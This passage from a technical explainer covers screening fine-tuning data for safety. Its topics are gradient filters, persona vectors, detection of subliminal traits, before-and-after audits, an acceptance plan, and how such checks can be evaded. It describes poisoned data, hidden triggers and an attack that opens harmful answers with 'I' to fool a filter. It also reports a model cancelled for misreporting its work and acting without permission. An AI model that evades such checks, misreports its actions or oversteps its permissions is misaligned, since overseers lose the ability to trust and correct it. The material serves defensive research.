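A logit is the raw score a model gives a possible next token, and the function *g* turns the gradient into the training update, apart from its sign and the learning rate. *S* is high when the model is likely to begin its answer to a harmful request with "I", as in "I can't help with that", and low when it is likely to begin with "Sure". Training moves the parameters against the gradient of the loss, so a positive harm score means that training on the example makes "Sure" more likely relative to "I".

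A program then looks for two groups in the scores and sets the cut-off between them. If it finds only one group, it removes examples more than two standard deviations above the mean, which is about 2% of them if the scores are normally distributed. The developer tunes a new model on the remaining data and tests again, adjusting the cut-off if necessary.

The scoring takes about as long as one pass of training. Hu and colleagues added 100 harmful examples to 1,000 ordinary summarisation examples and counted how often the tuned Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse harmful requests:

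| Added examples | No filter | OpenAI's moderation filter | GradShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to harmful questions | 98% | 75% | 1% |
| Obedience training with no explicit harm | 75% | 29% | 1% |

These figures look much better than DataShield's, but the task was easier because the researchers had planted a distinct group of bad examples. Alpaca and Dolly have no such group. GradShield also depends on a sound starting model. The filter stopped working when Hu and colleagues calculated the scores with a model already trained on harmful data. They also excluded hidden triggers and coded messages because those can get past the initial safety test.

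### Persona vectors

DataShield's compliance direction is closely related to persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025 for character traits such as sycophancy. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait. The persona vector is the difference between the average activations from responses that show the trait and the average activations from responses that don't. Later work built ten vectors from the Big Five model of personality, one for each end of its five scales, and found that they could be combined.

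A developer can track a model's activations along such a vector during tuning to see whether a trait is growing. Applying the same measurement to the training data can reveal a risk before tuning starts. Zhang and colleagues' best evidence for this comes from tuning Llama 3 on different sets of 1,000 Alpaca examples. The rate of harmful responses on DirectHarm4 was 63.8% after training on the examples with the largest compliance shifts, 36.8% with random examples, and 1.5% with those that had the smallest shifts.

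That experiment compared extremes, so it doesn't show how accurately the method would predict a small change from an ordinary dataset. The method also requires access to the model's activations, which companies rarely give to outsiders, and it covers only traits that someone has thought to describe.

### Detecting an unknown trait

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, developed a way to look for subliminal traits without naming them first. Their method, STIFLE, assumes that a generator's trait changes the tuned model in much the same way whatever the task, while the skills it learns vary between tasks. It has four steps:

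1. The generator writes datasets for several unrelated tasks.
2. The developer tunes a separate copy of one base model on each dataset and records the change in its parameters.
3. A program calculates the average change, Δ̄, and a matrix *S* that describes how the changes vary between tasks. It then finds the direction of *S*<sup>−1</sup>Δ̄, which favours changes that are consistent over those that are merely large.
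4. The developer exaggerates the model's movement along that direction and reads its responses to find out what the direction represents.

Suppose three datasets move a model by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 units along a trait and by 2, 6 and 10 units along a skill. The skill has a larger average shift (6 versus 1) but also a much larger variance (10.67 versus 0.02). Dividing each average by its variance gives 50 for the trait and 0.56 for the skill, so the trait dominates the result.

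Egan and colleagues tested the method on animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using ten tasks such as summarising news and listing musical instruments. In each test, they worked out the direction from nine tasks and applied it to a model tuned on the tenth. Removing enough of that direction suppressed the preference and barely reduced the model's skill at the task. Strengthening the direction made the model mention the animal even in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France.

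The method always finds some direction, whether or not the generator has a hidden trait, so a person has to interpret the result. It also requires a separate tuning run for each dataset. The experiments covered only one model, tuned with LoRA, and did not test misalignment or traits that appear only under certain conditions.

### Comparing behaviour before and after tuning

Developers can also give the original and tuned models the same new prompts and compare their responses. If possible, some prompts should be a random sample of recent requests from users who have agreed to this, since those reflect actual use better than invented ones. Serious problems may be too rare to appear in such a sample, so developers also need new prompts that give the model an opportunity to misbehave, such as harmful requests and programming tasks that can't be completed.

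Suppose that, of *n* prompts, the tuned model misbehaves on *b* where the original did not, and behaves well on *c* where the original misbehaved. The change in the rate of misbehaviour and its standard error are

$$
d=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad \text{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}
$$

Prompts on which both models behave the same way add nothing to the change.

Single prompts don't show how a model behaves over a long conversation, and replaying an old conversation works only until the new model responds differently. Automated auditing tools avoid both problems by using a model to play the user. In Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, an auditor model talks to the model under test and simulates any tools that model needs, and a judge scores the transcripts. Bloom, released two months later, generates new scenarios for a behaviour that a researcher describes. These tools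 cover far more situations than people could, but the judge's errors affect their results, and a model may behave differently if it detects that the situation is artificial.

A comparison of this kind led OpenAI to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. The model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*). OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

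The decision shows that a developer can treat worse behaviour as a reason to stop even when ability has improved. It doesn't show whether instruction data caused the problem, since a test of the finished model can't identify which training stage was responsible.

### An acceptance plan for 50,000 examples

Suppose a company wants to tune its assistant on 50,000 everyday examples written by another company's model. It sets these limits before training:

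| Check | What the company does | When it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Traces the generator, the assistant and the judge to their base models | The judge is related to either of the others |
| Audit | Has two people check 1,070 random examples | Fewer than 92% are correct, or any is dangerous |
| Tracing | Ranks all 50,000 by gradient and has people read the top 500 | Readers find a harmful pattern |
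| Usefulness | Compares the tuned model with a control on 1,000 real requests, using the judge and, for 200 of them, people | The judge's win rate is below 54%, or people prefer the control |
| Safety and honesty | Tests the original, tuned and control models on 500 new harmful requests and 500 impossible tasks | The tuned model's misbehaviour on either set may have risen by 2 points or more |

If an audit of this size gives a result of 92%, the lower end of the 95% interval is just above 90%. One H100 processor would take about 26 minutes to calculate gradients for the 50,000 examples at Reddy and colleagues' speed. The control is a copy of the assistant tuned with the same recipe on the same instructions, but with responses from the original assistant. Any difference between the control and the tuned model should come from the new responses or from chance.

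In a hypothetical example, 94% of the audited examples are correct and the tuned model wins 58% of comparisons. Of the 500 harmful requests, the original assistant complies with 10, the control with 12 and the tuned model with 31. The tuned model complies with 25 requests that the original refused and refuses 4 that the original complied with. Its compliance rate is therefore 21/500, or 4.2 percentage points, higher than the original's, with a standard error of 1.1 points and a 95% interval from 2.1 to 6.3 points.

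The company stops, despite the accurate examples and the higher win rate. It would also have stopped if the interval had run from −1 to 3 points, because the plan requires evidence that any increase is small. The control's result suggests that the new responses caused the increase, but Cao and colleagues found that the random seed alone can change compliance considerably. The company would need to repeat both training runs with other seeds before drawing that conclusion. It could then remove the highest-ranked examples, retrain and test again with new prompts.

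A dataset that passed every check could still cause harm. Even if the audit found no dangerous examples, the full dataset could contain about 140. A model trained to misbehave after three particular nonsense words would pass unless a tester happened to use them. The before-and-after comparison can't detect faults the original assistant already had, and none of the tests covers the effects of months of use.

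### When the checks become targets

These checks may become fixed targets, as benchmarks did. Someone who knows that GradShield compares "I" with "Sure" could begin every harmful response with "I". Hu and colleagues tried this by starting each one with "I can help with this." Without the filter, the tuned model refused none of the harmful requests in the test, but with it, the model failed to refuse 7% of them. This is encouraging, but an attacker who could calculate the scores might find examples that evade the filter.

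Developers can also defeat a check unintentionally by trying again until something passes. If a harmful dataset has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and a developer tries ten equally harmful versions, the chance that at least one passes is

$$
1-0.95^{10}\approx 40\%
$$

Using new prompts for each attempt doesn't solve this problem. But the chance falls to about 2% if the first version to pass must also pass a second, equally strict test with new prompts and no further attempts.

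The objection therefore holds for any check that developers use repeatedly to choose or repair their data. As with benchmarks, they can reserve some prompts and human graders for the final decision, but this works only if a failure at that stage can stop a release.
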